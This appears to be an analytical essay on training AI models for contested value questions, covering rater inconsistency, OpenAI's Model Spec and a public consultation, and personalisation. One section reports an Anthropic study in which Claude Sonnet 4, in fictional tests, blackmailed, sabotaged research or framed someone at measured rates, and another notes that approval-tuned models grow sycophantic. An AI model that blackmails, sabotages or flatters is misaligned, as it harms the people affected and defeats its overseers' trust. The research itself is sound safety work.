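| Kind of rating | What happens | Scores from one rater | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no opinion but gives a score anyway | A greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
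| Constructed preference | The rater forms an opinion on the spot from whatever comes to mind | A neutral reply on whether Kanye is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the score cautiously |
| Measurement artefact | The task, or a careless reading of it, distorts the score | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |

Verdicts on the wedding probably belong mostly in the second row. A rater thinking about family independence may find "only you can decide" respectful, then find it evasive a week later after an argument with a brother. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such a rating contains some information. Someone who prefers one answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and a developer can reasonably train on it.

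The researchers classified 44 repeated ratings and counted 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a real but unsettled opinion. These proportions don't describe PRISM as a whole, because the researchers had selected cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points. They also used the content to help distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences. A changed score for a greeting counted as a non-attitude because nobody has a reason to care about greetings, so their finding that non-attitudes cluster on trivial content is partly true by definition.

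In a wider count of 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges, each pair rated by the same person, the two scores differed by 15 points or more in 136 pairs (20%). In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people scored how harmful a prompt was. When two prompts meant the same thing in different words, 71% of the score pairs were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. Most ratings were fairly steady, but a large minority changed with the occasion or the wording.

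Whether more raters would fix this depends on how raters without a firm view choose. Suppose 70% of a panel has a firm view of the wedding, and 70% of those people prefer the answer that tells the user to apologise. If everyone else chooses at random, that answer wins with 64% of the votes. If everyone else picks the friendlier answer because it is pleasant to read, the answer recommending an apology loses with 49%. Adding more raters who choose in the same way would make that percentage more precise but would not correct the result.

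Ghafouri and colleagues found a lean of this kind in PluriHarms, where the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the other half. Part of the gap may come from the scale, because a rater who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so a developer can't avoid it by recruiting different kinds of people.

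Raters may also disagree because they interpret the same word differently, an artefact that is harder to find. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another comforting, and both may apply their own meaning consistently for months. A developer could mistake this for a difference in values and train a separate model for each rater, when clearer instructions would have been enough.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating a small share of the questions to measure how stable the answers are. They say it is not yet known whether removing unstable raters would improve a reward model. Removing them could make the model worse at judging family quarrels. A person who sees merit in both sides may well rank them differently on different days, and may be a better judge than someone whose rankings stay the same.

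### How OpenAI's rules treat contested questions

People writing rules can debate a sentence for weeks, rather than having to form an opinion during a shift as raters do, and can then publish it for others to criticise. OpenAI's Model Spec has addressed disagreement since its first version in May 2024. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists that version's default behaviours, which included assuming an objective point of view, encouraging fairness and kindness, and not trying to change anyone's mind.

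In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* put more emphasis on people's freedom to explore and debate ideas. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* quotes the line "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda" and presents it as a major shift from avoiding controversial topics. The change in the written rules looks smaller, because the 2024 defaults already called for objectivity, not silence. The line also leaves room for evasion on personal questions, since a chatbot can discuss weddings for several paragraphs without telling the user whether they were in the wrong.

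Later versions specify how easily each rule can be overridden. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) assigns every instruction one of five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody can override a root rule, but a hint in the conversation is enough to override a guideline, such as the one against swearing. If a user asks the model to play a realistic pirate, for example, it will swear without being told to.

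OpenAI explained in March 2026 that objectivity is at the user level, which means that only an explicit instruction can override it. In the wedding example, a distressed message should make the reply gentler without changing the verdict, but the model may follow a request to "argue my side as strongly as you can". OpenAI also promises not to use its own hidden instructions in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity.

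One of the published examples shows how a rule that appears neutral can settle a moral question. A user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved reply provides the plan, while in the rejected one the model insists on discussing the ethics first. OpenAI uses the example to illustrate intellectual freedom and not being judgemental. Someone who thinks selling cigarettes is wrong might expect a good adviser to mention it, but following the rule means rejecting that view of good advice.

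The October 2026 revision made the rules more relevant to ordinary family life. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it added defaults on supporting human agency and following relevant social norms, and defined care as attending to the circumstances of people affected by the model's actions. Those people could include a sister who isn't in the conversation, which would be a change from the InstructGPT labellers' instructions to put helpfulness to the user first.

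The new Spec also distinguishes what users want now from what they might want after thinking it over. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which a user might later regret sending an angry email, and the model can raise that possibility. The model should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. So a model could ask whether the user will be glad in ten years to have left the sister's messages unanswered, and then leave the choice to them.

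Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who compared the two texts, considers the new Spec philosophically and practically similar to the old one. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. This matters a great deal for subjective questions, because "Follow relevant social norms" is easy to apply when everyone involved has the same norms, but many disputes are about the norms themselves.

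### Asking the public about the rules

In 2025 OpenAI compared its rules with the preferences of about 1,000 people, in an exercise it called collective alignment. About a third of them lived in the United States and the rest in 18 other countries, and all had to be able to read English. Each person reviewed between five and twenty prompts whose ideal answer might be a matter of opinion. For every prompt they ranked four answers, explained their choices and wrote criteria for a good answer. OpenAI took one of the answers from GPT-4o and generated the other three to cover different realistic opinions, which partly avoids the problem of answers that are all alike.

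OpenAI had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Spec, which the participants did not read. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement is hard to interpret. No single ranking can agree with everyone when people disagree, so the figure could be close to the best possible result or well below it. The ranking model had already been trained on data about human preferences, which OpenAI acknowledges probably affected how it interpreted the rules. It might have matched the participants fairly well without the Spec. Running the model without the Spec would show how much of the agreement came from the rules.

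OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed amendments in two ways. In one, a reasoning model searched for patterns, drafted changes and tested whether they raised agreement with the public. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes by hand. The automated method missed, for example, that people would want a model to pick up indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the researcher noticed this.

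OpenAI adopted some of the proposals, deferred others and rejected some on principle or because they weren't practical. Some proposals clarified existing rules, and others would have changed a principle. The more authority a rule had, the less willing OpenAI was to change it. Its reviewers also considered dangers that participants had no reason to think about when ranking single answers, such as the possibility that a more permissive rule would allow large-scale political manipulation.

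Such a review is sensible, but it meant that the public could only advise OpenAI, which made the decisions. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final wording expressed what they had meant. It also focused on preferences that people shared and left their disagreements to future research. The exercise could therefore correct a rule that most people disliked, but not settle a question that divides them, such as what a person owes a sister.

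### The authors and interpreters of the rules

A published rule has an advantage over a labeller's ranking, which doesn't record the labeller's reasons, because anyone can quote the rule, find a case where it gives a bad result and demand a change. OpenAI also says that a public target for the model's behaviour helps people tell whether a particular behaviour is intended or a mistake.

The people who write the Spec then choose its values. Dozens of people at OpenAI have written parts of it, anyone there can propose changes, and staff from research, safety, law, communications and other departments give input. This process is more deliberate than a contractor choosing between two replies, but not obviously more representative. The writers all work for one company, which has products to sell and a reputation to protect, and one of the Spec's stated goals is to maintain OpenAI's licence to operate.

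General wording also leaves part of the decision to the model that applies the rule. According to OpenAI, the rule that a model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum could lead to quite different rankings depending on how the reader interprets it, and the interpretation may vary with the model used. A grading model inherits leanings from its base model and fine-tuning, so two graders with identical instructions might disagree about whether "you owe her an apology" shows care for the sister or disrespect for the user's choice.

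Written rules therefore shift much of the problem rather than remove it, but they make it easier to see and correct, especially when the rules are specific. Outsiders could use paired stories to test a rule such as "Don't change the verdict because the user sounds confident", but not one such as "Act with care".

### Teaching reasons as well as verdicts

No set of rules can mention every quarrel, so a model has to extend its principles to cases that it never saw in training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied how well this works at Anthropic, whose Claude models follow a written "constitution". They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could reach a goal through blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing someone for a crime. They then fine-tuned it on different examples and measured how often it misbehaved:

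| Examples used in fine-tuning | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar situations in which the assistant behaves well | 15% |
| Similar situations in which it also explains its ethical reasons | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as much material of that kind | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face their own ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice without a final rewrite to fit the constitution | 19% |

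Training on examples of good conduct alone made little difference, even though the examples closely resembled the test. Adding reasons worked much better. Training on advice to users achieved the same result as the largest set of similar situations with about one twenty-eighth of the text, even though the advice resembled the test far less. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader check of its behaviour, which suggests that it had learned more than how to pass one test.

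Kutasov and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing the plain examples in the second row. Selecting them by the scores of the model Anthropic then used to predict human preferences worked even worse than having a language model pick the ones where the assistant behaved well. The researchers thought the preference model was poor at judging proper conduct in these situations. So a score learned from human preferences was a weak guide in cases far from ordinary chat, and a written principle with reasons worked better.

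The team also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well, and the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. But after this training, models still answered differently when the researchers asked what "Claude" thinks than when they asked what "you" think.

All of these tests had a right answer that almost nobody disputes. The experiments show that a model can apply a principle against blackmail in an unfamiliar setting, but in a family quarrel two accepted principles usually conflict, such as loyalty to a sister and the freedom to make one's own choices. A model that generalised well would then apply the constitution writers' way of balancing the two to thousands of quarrels they never considered. The decisive step in producing the advice was also a rewrite by Claude, so the examples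 reflected one model's interpretation of the constitution.

Other results are less encouraging. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues trained models on one value at a time and found that the similarity between two written values hardly predicted how training on one would affect the other. OpenAI likewise lists unintended generalisation among the reasons its models don't fully follow the Spec. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, the company is looking for new training methods to help models absorb the revised principles.

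The two sets of findings are compatible. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on situations much like those in their test, its misconduct on the test fell, but its results on separate automated audits did not improve. Researchers could usefully repeat their comparison with subjective questions by training one copy of a model on verdicts and another on verdicts with reasons, then checking which copy gives the same judgement to both sides of an unfamiliar quarrel.

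### One shared model or many adapted ones

If people disagree about family duty, a developer could adapt the model to each group or user instead of looking for one answer. OpenAI accepts that no single set of behaviours will suit everyone and suggests that future work could define several defaults for different value systems. Researchers can use the data in PRISM's individual profiles to attempt this.

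A chatbot that adapts to its users' customs can give them better advice. In some families, missing a wedding requires a serious reason, so a chatbot that treats attendance as optional gives their members bad advice. A user may follow it and be surprised by how angry the family is. A model shared by all users would make this mistake with every family whose customs were unknown to the people who rated its answers and wrote its rules.

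A model adapted to a user's approval, however, would become more sycophantic and have little data to learn from. Suppose someone prefers the reproachful answer to the reassuring one 70% of the time, depending on their mood. One click misrepresents their usual preference 30% of the time, and the majority of five independent clicks still does so about 16% of the time. Adapting to groups provides more data, but the model has to guess a person's opinion from their country or religion. Elle found that giving reward models a person's group did not reliably bring the models' preferences closer to that group's survey answers.

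Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's October 2026 Spec has a new section on how earlier conversations and stored memories should inform the model's understanding of what a user intends and prefers. The 2025 version had already ruled out letting personalisation and localisation in ChatGPT override anything above guideline level, except where the law requires it. Objectivity is above that level, so a remembered fact about the user may change a verdict's tone or examples but shouldn't make the verdict less objective.

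When a user describes a quarrel, it may help to separate the customs of the people involved from the user's own wishes. If a user who missed their sister's wedding says, "In my family, you only miss a wedding if you're in hospital", that is evidence of what the sister had reason to expect, and it counts against the user if they stayed at home for no good reason. "I don't believe in family obligations" is mainly evidence about the user. A model that adapts to the family's customs can be fair to both siblings, because the same customs would apply if the sister told the story.

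A developer could test for this by giving the model both siblings' accounts, each mentioning the same custom. If one sibling has moved abroad and no longer accepts the custom, the model has no common standard to apply. A useful reply would explain that the verdict depends on whose expectations count, and that the siblings may never have talked about it.
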